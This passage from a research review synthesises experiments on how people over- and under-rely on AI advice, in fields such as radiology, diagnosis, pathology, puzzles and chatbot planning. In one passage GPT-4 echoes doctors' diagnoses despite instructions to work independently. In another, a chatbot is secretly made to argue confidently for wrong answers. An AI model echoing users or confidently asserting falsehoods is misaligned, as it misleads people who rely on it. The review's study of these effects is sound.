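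People were fairly good at deciding when to switch to the AI's answer. They switched in 59% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. On the measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, that is a relative AI reliance of 59% and a relative self-reliance of 84%, both higher than in the hotel-review experiment. The choice was harder than one would expect from the AI's overall accuracy of 92.5%. People saw the AI's verdict only when it differed from their own answer, which excluded most of its correct verdicts, so it was right in only 64% of the cases they saw. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's. They were less confident when they correctly switched than when they correctly kept their own answer.

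In another experiment, 80 participants could press a key to see the AI's verdict. They did so on about 27% of pairs and tended to follow what they saw, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Converted into rates for a typical person and pair, the study's statistical model implies that overreliance fell from about 30% to 23%, which was not statistically significant, and underreliance rose from 4.4% to 5.1%, which was barely significant. Accuracy hardly changed.

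In the remaining experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for a numerical score showing how similar the AI judged the faces to be. They asked for the score when they doubted the verdict, and then followed the verdict less often, even when it was right.

### Radiologists who kept their first answers

Professionals may behave differently, because they have their own routines and more reason to trust their own judgment. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, with a red triangle beside every finding it gave a probability of at least 60%. The other eight recorded their findings for the whole image before revealing the AI's assessment, and could then revise them.

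After seeing the AI's answer, the eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 5% of cases. The answer-first results are therefore close to what these radiologists would have achieved without AI.

The group that saw the advice immediately did rely on the triangles. They reported 48% of the findings that the AI rated just above its 60% threshold and 20% of those just below, a 28-point jump for a small difference in the AI's confidence. In the answer-first group the jump was 15 points. Since that group hardly used the advice, most of its jump must reflect real differences between the findings, which leaves roughly 13 points for the triangle's effect on the immediate-advice group. The triangles had less influence on findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of the immediate-advice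 group and 65% of the answer-first group reported it, compared with 76% and 65% for less serious findings.

The "correct" answer for each finding was a majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists, so the researchers compared right and wrong AI advice using the findings on which they expected experts to agree most. Compared with seeing the advice immediately, answering first lowered overreliance (errors when the AI was wrong) from 38% to 34% and raised underreliance (errors when the AI was right) from 4% to 6%. The study tested so few radiologists that either change could be due to chance. Across all findings, radiologists were 91% accurate with immediate advice and 90% accurate when they answered first, compared with 94% for the AI alone.

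Seeing that the AI disagreed also had less effect on what the answer-first group planned to do next. When they reported an urgent finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the other group. Some radiologists never asked for one, so these averages are uncertain, but they are consistent with the answer-first group having made up their minds before they saw the AI's advice.

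Weakening the AI's influence makes sense only if that influence was too strong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Having such radiologists decide before seeing the AI's answer may lead them to give it even less weight.

### Doctors with an AI as first or second opinion

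How reluctant people are to revise their answers may depend on how the software presents a disagreement. In the radiology experiment, people had to notice the triangles and reopen an image they had finished. For *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 that listed the doctor's diagnoses next to its own, marked where they differed, and criticised each diagnosis.

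The 70 doctors in the trial worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to answer first, using ordinary references such as medical databases, and then consult the AI. Graders scored all the answers without knowing which group they came from.

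Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. Doctors who answered first scored 75%, then revised their answers after seeing the AI's and scored 82%. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of that seven-point gain may come from taking a second look at the case.

The three-point advantage for seeing the AI first could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from about −2 to 8 points. On the parts of the score that would affect a patient most, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the advantage was 8.9 points, with an interval from 1 to 16. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and this is one of several comparisons they made. Still, the trial doesn't support the idea that doctors do better by committing to an answer first, even though the doctors who did so had the small advantage of seeing the side-by-side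 comparison automatically, while the others had to ask for it.

The trial did not score cases separately by whether the AI was right, so it gives no rates of overreliance or underreliance. The closest measure is how the answer-first doctors' scores for the diagnosis and next steps changed after they consulted the AI. The scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. Either the AI or the second look caused those drops.

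The doctors pasted their answers into the chat with the case, and the AI often echoed them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. This was a further problem, which the face-matching and radiology studies could not have had. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. Such an echo is worse than no second opinion, because the doctor may take it as confirmation. The obvious remedy is to have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

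### Pathologists two weeks apart

Researchers can also collect a first answer only as a baseline, long enough beforehand that people are unlikely to remember it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

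The AI reduced the typical error in the estimates from about 14 percentage points to 12. But for one common genetic test, the important question is whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells. On that question, the experts switched from their earlier judgement to the AI's in 67 of 560 cases, and 38 of those switches were for the worse. Those 38 are 7% of all judgements, which is not the same as an overreliance rate.

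To measure how far the experts moved, the researchers used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That weight is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good, so a positive weight is not in itself a bias. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Time pressure also made harmful reversals worse, raising their average error from 19 points to 28, though it did not make them more common.

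These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. Visual estimates of cell counts vary a lot, so an expert who says 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 harmful reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. The countdown would also make the first estimates noisier, which alone would make them worse predictors of the later ones. Because the round without AI always came first, the experiment cannot show whether asking for an answer immediately before the advice would have helped.

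### Whether extra time loosens the anchor

If people stop adjusting because their time and effort are limited, more time should help even when they see the advice from the start. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass a course. After some practice, each worker made 36 predictions, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each, and could not move on early. In eight of these cases, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct AI prediction.

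With 10 seconds, people accepted 52% of the reversed predictions. With 25 seconds, this overreliance fell to 33%, though the trend was only just distinguishable from chance. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had, so the extra time did not seem to make them more suspicious of it in general.

The reversed predictions were an easy test because the evidence on the screen went against the advice, whereas an AI's real mistakes tend to occur where the evidence is misleading. The workers had also heard that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right in only 58% of the cases they judged. Someone who believed the higher figure could reasonably have given the advice a lot of weight, so some of the effect attributed to anchoring may be misplaced trust.

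A second experiment, with 479 people, used the AI's real mistakes. Some participants had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident, while others had about 18 seconds for every case. When the AI was unsure and wrong, participants with 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for those with about 18 seconds. Based on the first experiment, the expected gain was about eight points. People who had 25 seconds and no AI were right on 62% of the same cases, so the extra time recovered almost none of the accuracy lost to the AI's advice.

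Giving people the longer time and also telling them that the AI was unsure raised accuracy on those cases to 43.8%. No group received that information without the change in timing, so the information alone may explain the entire increase. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, with or without AI. Varying the time without explaining why may have backfired, since people then agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88%.

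### Break-even points and the cost in time

Three of these comparisons include both rates needed for the break-even rule. The last column shows how accurate an AI would have to be for the change to help, if people's behaviour stayed the same.

| Change from showing advice immediately | Overreliance | Underreliance | Improves accuracy if the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching, advice on request (rough conversion) | 30% → 23% | 4.4% → 5.1% | less than about 91% of the time |
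| Face matching, advice only after disagreement | 28% → 38% | 6.0% → 4.3% | more than about 85% of the time |
| Radiology, advice after a first answer | 38% → 34% | 4% → 6% | less than about 67% of the time |

Where delaying the advice reduced overreliance, it did so by four to seven points, but people also rejected one or two more of every hundred correct recommendations. Because the AIs were right more than 90% of the time, those extra rejections outweighed the benefit. In radiology, a four-point fall in overreliance would break even with a rise in underreliance of only about a quarter of a point, but the actual rise was two points. The one version that may have raised accuracy did so by getting people to accept more good advice. All three break-even figures are based on small differences and could change a lot with more data.

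A hospital might still accept the radiology result if following wrong AI advice did far more harm than ignoring correct advice. For an AI that was right 94% of the time, it would have to do about eight times as much harm.

Answering first adds less time than one might expect. Radiologists in both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but their times varied so much that the study could have missed a difference of a minute. In the diagnosis trial, answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 9%, which could be due to chance. Six of the 43 answer-first doctors did not follow the procedure, for instance by giving the AI the case without their own answers. Without these six, the difference was 92 seconds, or 15%, and unlikely to be due to chance.

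The drawback seems larger to the people doing the work. Radiologists who gave their own answer first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were much less likely to feel that it saved them time. In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) showed six Danish ophthalmologists a prototype with several safeguards against anchoring, including a request to justify the decision and a prompt to consider the opposite. The doctors recognised the danger of anchoring but worried about the delay in a clinic that has an hour to finish each screening while the patient waits. Asking for a second decision only when the person and the AI disagree would limit that delay. In the face-matching experiment, they disagreed on about 15% of the pairs.

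## Partial explanations and the cost of checking: route-finding and proofreading

A partial explanation shows people the AI's suggested answer at once but only some of the reasoning steps behind it, so they have to supply the rest themselves. Waits and answer-first workflows instead control when people see the AI's advice.

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected short texts. Each task came with a suggested solution and either no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

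### A route with a missing step

A small made-up graph shows what a partial explanation leaves out. Suppose someone has to find the shortest route from A to E using these roads:

| Road | A–B | B–C | A–C | C–D | D–E | C–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The AI suggests that the shortest route has length 9. Without an explanation, a person checking this has to compare all four possible routes, and will find that A–B–C–D–E has length 8.

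A full explanation shows the AI's route, A–C–D–E. Its roads add up to 9, so the person only has to check whether any part could be shorter. Going from A to C through B takes 4 instead of 5, so the suggestion is wrong.

A partial explanation might show only the road from A to C, leaving the person to work out how the AI got from C to E in the remaining distance of 4. Finishing the route is meant to make them look at the lengths and notice the shortcut. But working out the missing step takes the same effort when the suggestion is right, and that effort could also discourage people from following good advice. In proofreading, a partial explanation can similarly point out some of the errors in a text and leave the reader to find the others.

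According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary of the results, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

### What the ranking implies about forcing

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised by how little time many participants in their online study spent on the explanations. On the forcing account, these people need something to make them think, and withholding information can do that. On the cost account, they have judged that reading the explanation isn't worth the effort, and they will check the advice once checking is easy enough.

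Both accounts can explain why partial explanations beat no explanation, because a partial explanation gives people some information and leaves them some work. But partial explanations did worse than full ones, when they should have done better if the missing step helped by making people think. In these tasks, the lost information therefore mattered more than any extra thinking.

This is a limited test of forcing, though, because people could still see the suggested answer and accept it without filling in the missing step. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes cognitive forcing as withholding the AI's decision at first while giving people information that explains it. A partial explanation shows the decision and withholds some of the reasons. The result is therefore evidence against withholding the AI's reasons, but little evidence about withholding its answer,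 which is what the forcing functions in the meal-planning experiment did.

The effect also depended on the person and the task. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), de Jong reports that participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. Need for cognition had a similar influence to the one Buçinca and colleagues found. Both patterns are to be expected if people weigh the effort of the missing step, which is a greater burden for those who find the task hard or dislike effortful thinking.

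### The cost account

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. A person can accept the AI's suggestion, solve the task alone or check the suggestion, using an explanation if there is one. People weigh the likely benefits of each option against the time and effort it takes, usually without being aware of it.

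A simplified version of the model fits on one line. Let *q* be the chance that the suggestion is wrong, *r* the value of a right answer, and *c* the effort of the easiest reliable way to get one. Someone who always accepts the suggestion is wrong a share *q* of the time. If checking removes all those errors, it is worth doing when:

*q* × *r* > *c*

An explanation changes this decision only if using it takes less effort than solving the task from scratch. It should therefore help more when the task is hard and when the explanation is easy to follow. Raising the reward *r* should also reduce overreliance. A more accurate AI should increase it, because checking is worth only a quarter as much if the AI is wrong 5% of the time instead of 20%.

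Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that explanations in earlier experiments failed because they saved too little effort. For example, adding up an AI's estimates for each ingredient in a photographed meal may be about as much work as estimating the whole meal.

### Five studies with mazes

In a test of the model, 731 online workers judged which of four exits a maze led to. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route carefully could see the mistake. Some people saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, while others saw only the suggested exit.

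| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze; highlighted route or none | Highlights reduced overreliance in large mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Highlighted route or written directions | Less overreliance with highlights |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from earlier studies | How obvious the explanation made an error | No overreliance with the most obvious version |
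| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for a right answer | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Size of the maze; type of explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations in harder mazes and for highlights over written directions |

In large mazes, highlights substantially reduced overreliance. The paper's estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, highlights cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion to slightly less than a fifth of what they were, which would lower an overreliance rate of 50% to about 15%. Accuracy also rose compared with showing only the suggested exit. Since the AI was right in 80% of cases, any rise in underreliance was probably less than a quarter of the fall in overreliance. The forcing functions in the meal-planning experiment brought no such gain.

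The comparison between mazes of different sizes is weaker evidence for the model than it appears from the table. In small mazes, the estimate was so uncertain that highlights could have cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion almost ninefold or raised them fivefold. In medium mazes, the estimate somewhat favoured highlights. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance could explain why the effect was larger in large mazes.

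Changing the explanation gave a clearer result. The written directions ("left, left, up") described the same route as the highlights, but people had to trace each step on the maze themselves. They followed more wrong suggestions with the directions than with highlights in both medium and large mazes, and the directions worked no better than no explanation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra work makes people think, since tracing the route took plenty of work. However, the researchers recruited the written-directions group separately, after the first study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

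In Study 3, one highlight stopped where the AI's route hit a wall. It resembled a partial explanation and reduced overreliance compared with no explanation. But it was incomplete only when the AI was wrong, so the gap itself signaled an error, unlike a step left out of right and wrong suggestions alike. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each. A program that can detect an illegal route could also reject the answer, so this version shows how people behave when an error is obvious rather than offering a practical design.

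Raising the bonus reduced overreliance, but less than adding highlights did. If the estimates in study 4 are also in log-odds, raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5, while adding highlights cut them by a factor of about 12. This study included one extra wrong suggestion, so the AI was wrong in a quarter of the mazes. Compared with always following the AI, perfect checking would therefore have earned people about a quarter of a cent more per maze at the low bonus and 12.5 cents more at the high one.

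In study 5, people chose between working with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and also getting an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find how much people valued the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. So they valued explanations that saved effort, though they may have wanted to finish quickly rather than to catch errors.

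Together, the maze studies and the partial-explanation experiments favour the cost account for tasks like these. Forcing functions can still fit this account, since Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that they work by making it harder to rely on the AI, whereas a good explanation makes the AI easier to check. The difference matters for accuracy, because making reliance harder does not in itself help anyone tell right advice from wrong.

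In an exploratory analysis of medium mazes, highlights made less difference to people who enjoy effortful thinking, the group that seemed to gain most from forcing. The planned test in large mazes found no such pattern.

Full explanations could still hinder people from developing or keeping their own skills, which these experiments would not detect. De Jong notes that withholding the AI's suggestions may help novices learn to reason independently but may just be tedious for experts who can already evaluate the advice. Researchers have mostly tested such designs in single sessions, so they don't yet know whether the extra effort preserves people's skills.

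### Questions an explanation cannot settle

A highlighted route works because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Someone who can always tell whether the AI is right should accept its right answers and solve the remaining cases alone. If *p* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy on the cases it gets wrong, then:

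team accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a person who solves half of the other cases, the team reaches 90%.

Fok and Weld collected 29 published results to support their claim. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did better than either alone even when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations as verifiable or not after the results were known, and the maze experiment is one of their five successes.

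Under their theory, highlighting 90% of a maze route might still save enough effort to be useful, which fits the modest benefit of partial explanations. They were less optimistic about shortest-path questions. They predicted that people choosing the nearest of three exits would need to see the shortest route to all three, because a route to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. The full explanations of de Jong and colleagues still reduced overreliance in a shortest-path task. This suggests that an explanation can help people catch errors without proving the answer, as in the small graph above, where the AI's route gave the person something specific to improve on. The result doesn't refute the prediction, which was about whether a person working with the AI would outperform either one alone.

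In many important decisions, nothing shows that a recommendation is wrong as clearly as a wall shows that a route is blocked. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime. An explanation can list the factors behind the prediction, such as age, but nobody can use them to establish what the person will do. Software that judges whether a film review is positive can highlight the words that influenced it, but a reader still has to weigh them against the rest of the review. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle where Albert Einstein was born.

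When the evidence is ambiguous, explanations can become less useful as decisions get harder, the opposite of what the cost account predicts for mazes. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, had 200 people read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options. About half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they judged the same biographies without AI. The highlights reduced overreliance when most people agreed on the profession, but this benefit disappeared as disagreement grew. For the hardest biographies, the highlights may have increased overreliance. A large maze takes more effort than a small one but still has one clear answer. An ambiguous biography may take no longer to read than a clear one, but readers can't tell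 from the highlighted words which of two plausible professions is right.

Explanations that people can't verify may still persuade them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% without a measurable change in how often people overrode wrong advice. This reduction in underreliance helps when the AI is usually right. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (2023), which included a simulated radiology task, likewise found that explanations often improved accuracy but did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it.

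People may rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence, even when they can check it. In *The Performance--Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), annotators opened the reference text about 12 times per 20 samples when they saw coloured highlights alone, but only 9 times when the highlights came with an explanation. This comparison was exploratory. Explanations that draw on the evidence itself may be safer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that such explanations did not increase overreliance in a fact-checking task compared with no explanation. However, it warns that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, especially when the documents are too long or complex for people to notice the omissions.

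An explanation can help people even if it doesn't let them verify the AI's recommendation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes Fok and Weld's claim, arguing that information can improve a decision without revealing the answer. For instance, a doctor who learns that an AI is unreliable can give more weight to what they know about the patient, even though they can't tell whether its latest diagnosis is correct.

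## Friction in work with chatbots: plan checks, questions, warnings and rewards

Chatbots often produce something longer than a single recommendation to accept or reject, such as a five-page report or a plan for writing one. The text may contain one mistake among many sound passages, and the reader has to find that mistake even though it is written as fluently as the rest.

Even people trained in AI miss such faults. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Physicians given suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. In a trial with 111 novice medical students,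 *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones didn't improve it significantly compared with no explanation.

### Checking an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show users a plan listing the steps the AI proposes to take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing functions, which earlier researchers had applied to single recommendations, would help people review such plans.

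The 214 participants, recruited online in the UK and the US, each reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. The first task, a short library notice, was a warm-up. The others were a report on reviews of an app, a persuasive essay, a summary of council minutes and a news brief. The researchers had prepared the texts in advance with GPT-4o, so all participants saw the same ones. Three plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. The plan for the app report, for example, included a step to emphasise what users commonly praised, although many reviews complained of unreliable syncing and vanishing reminders. The plan for the council minutes had no step for listing follow-up actions, which the task had asked for.

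People first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. They then went through one of four versions of the interface:

- **No prompt** (60 people): they clicked a "Proceed" button.
- **Assumptions** (45 people): they opened at least one step of the plan and chose the assumptions behind it from two options, or wrote their own.
- **What-if** (50 people): they picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
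- **Both** (59 people): they answered the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions.

Afterwards, participants rated readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error. Accepting a faulty draft counted as overreliance, and rejecting one of the two sound drafts counted as underreliance.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points, unless almost everyone or almost no one missed the errors. No other difference in overreliance was reliable, including those between each prompt and a plain "Proceed" button. The paper's main claim that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance therefore depends on a comparison with the what-if prompt, which may itself have made people less careful.

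The prompts did not seem to reduce acceptance of sound drafts. Underreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with no prompt, though none of these differences was reliable. But each person judged only two sound drafts, one of them a 45-word notice, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

An appendix reports a regression that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. It reverses the order of the raw results, putting the assumptions group last with 33% of judgements accurate, compared with 52% for no prompt and 58% for what-if. It also shows people being more accurate on drafts with errors, while the raw figures show the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the regression predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements. If so, the odds of a mistake with the assumptions prompt were less than half those with no prompt. But the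 appendix gives two very different p-values for that comparison, 0.002 and 0.33, so it doesn't establish whether the assumptions prompt works better than no prompt.

Besides making people pause, the assumptions prompt gave anyone who opened the faulty step in the app report a strong hint about what was wrong with it. The two options for that step were that highlighting positives matters most for the team's confidence and that a balanced view is more persuasive. No question addressed the step missing from the council plan, because the questions covered only the steps that were there.

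Dropout may also have helped the assumptions group's results. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started out nearly equal in size. If they did, at least about a quarter of the assumptions group left before the end, and those who stayed may have been more diligent.

### What the participants thought helped

The prompts did not detectably increase overall workload. When people rated the prompts themselves, they found the assumptions questions the least demanding, and reliably less demanding than answering both sets. People who saw no prompt felt the least support for critical thinking, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

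The closest measure of trust is the change in people's readiness ratings. People in the assumptions group revised their ratings more often than those in the no-prompt and what-if groups, but the difference was no longer reliable after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for individual differences. The measure also counts changes in both directions, so someone who became more confident in a faulty draft would count as having reconsidered.

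People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not reliably reduce overreliance. The evidence is weak for the paper's conclusion that users found what-if more helpful than assumptions while assumptions worked better. The helpfulness ratings of the two single prompts did not differ reliably, and in separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred assumptions and four preferred what-if. One interviewee called what-if "more mental work than I expected".

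The interviews show more about what people did. Five of the 12 relied mainly on the draft, and seven looked at the source material only after seeing the AI's work. Both prompts led people to go back to steps and documents they had skipped. Going back matters because the error in the app report is fairly obvious from the reviews but can't be detected from the cheerful draft alone.

### Clarifying questions and questions that prompt reasoning

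Some questions make people check less. Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer, such as whether the user would rather install a smart lock or have someone else do it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people three everyday planning scenarios each, and half of the participants answered two such questions in every scenario. One of the chatbot's three replies met all the stated requirements. The other two each broke one, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be in place within a week.

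| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a reply with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Acceptance rose by similar amounts for good and bad replies, so people became less critical but no worse at telling the two apart. By the break-even rule, this rise in acceptance would improve accuracy with any chatbot that is right more than about 46% of the time.

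That calculation overstates the benefit of the questions because it counts every request to change a correct reply as an error, when people may just have preferred a different hotel. The chatbot also tailored its replies to the preferences of those who answered questions, which gave them a good reason to accept more. An unnecessary request usually takes a minute, while a lock that arrives too late could ruin the plan.

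The questions seem to have made people less careful mainly about the topics they covered. People accepted 60% of replies unchanged when the mistake was in a part that a question had addressed, and 43% when it was elsewhere, which is close to the rate without any questions. The mistakes never contradicted the preference people had just expressed, so they could see that the chatbot had followed it and may have concluded that the rest of the paragraph was fine too. With the questions, people reported more satisfaction and a stronger sense that the chatbot understood them, but no more trust in it.

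A chatbot can also ask questions that prompt the user to reason about a claim. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, turned an AI's explanations into such questions. For example, a system could ask whether one patient's recovery proves that a drug works, instead of explaining that it doesn't. In an experiment, 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. The questions helped them recognise flawed statements better than ordinary explanations or no feedback did, and made them keener to check other sources.

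General distrust could produce the same result, so a designer would also need to know whether people still accepted the valid statements as often as before. Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* presents the technique as a way to reduce overreliance but cautions that such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

### Why general warnings do little

After the clarifying-question experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each planted mistake and asked people whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed it had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected that something was wrong and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. These answers rely on memory, but they suggest that doubt is of little use unless people can tell what specifically is wrong.

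A general warning can make users doubt a chatbot only in general, not a particular answer. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak and colleagues randomly assigned 186 fourth-year medical students to see or not see a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that important information needs checking. The students chose between two possible diagnoses for each of three written cases. After each answer, they received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. The warning did not change how they used this advice.

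The cases deliberately included signs of both diagnoses, so neither piece of advice was clearly right or wrong, and the trial cannot measure rates of overreliance or underreliance. It can show only whether the warning made students more resistant to advice in general. If the warning did not, it is also unlikely to have led them to reject much good advice.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to plausible but false claims from chatbots. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it, because a person can do any one of these without the others. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one experiment they cite, people became more sceptical of AI overall but were still swayed by specific false claims.

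More specific help seems to work better. Across three domains, describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people spot its errors and rely on it appropriately. Links to sources also tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. This fits the maze studies' account, in which reliance depends on the effort of checking, since a link makes an answer easier to check and an explanation may only make it sound complete. Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence on specific warnings promising but still limited.

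### Rewards, feedback and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. In three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

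People could consult a chatbot on each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong one on others. In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot on just over half the puzzles and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to one solved 71% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with access were also 12 points more confident than those without, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

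The 80% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answer was the one they were most likely to reach on their own. Its errors lowered accuracy by 14 points overall, and people opened it on 53% of the puzzles it got wrong. If the people who opened it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one about 27% of the times they opened it.

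People who scored higher on need for cognition opened the chatbot less often, but when they did open it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. In a second experiment, limiting some people to 30 seconds per puzzle lowered their accuracy but did not detectably change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The first two rows below cover only the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot.

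| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Overreliance dropped from 80% to about 58%, and underreliance from about 12% to 8%. If people behaved the same way with other AIs, accuracy would improve no matter how often those AIs were right. None of the forcing functions or answer-first procedures in earlier experiments clearly reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

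The bottom row suggests why. Without the chatbot, rewards and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points, more than they did with it. People probably worked harder on the puzzles themselves, and someone who has solved a puzzle can recognise both good and bad advice about it. But the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered the accuracy of people who got rewards and feedback by about 19 points compared with working alone, against 12 points for people who got neither. That difference could be due to chance, because each person worked on only one puzzle without the chatbot.

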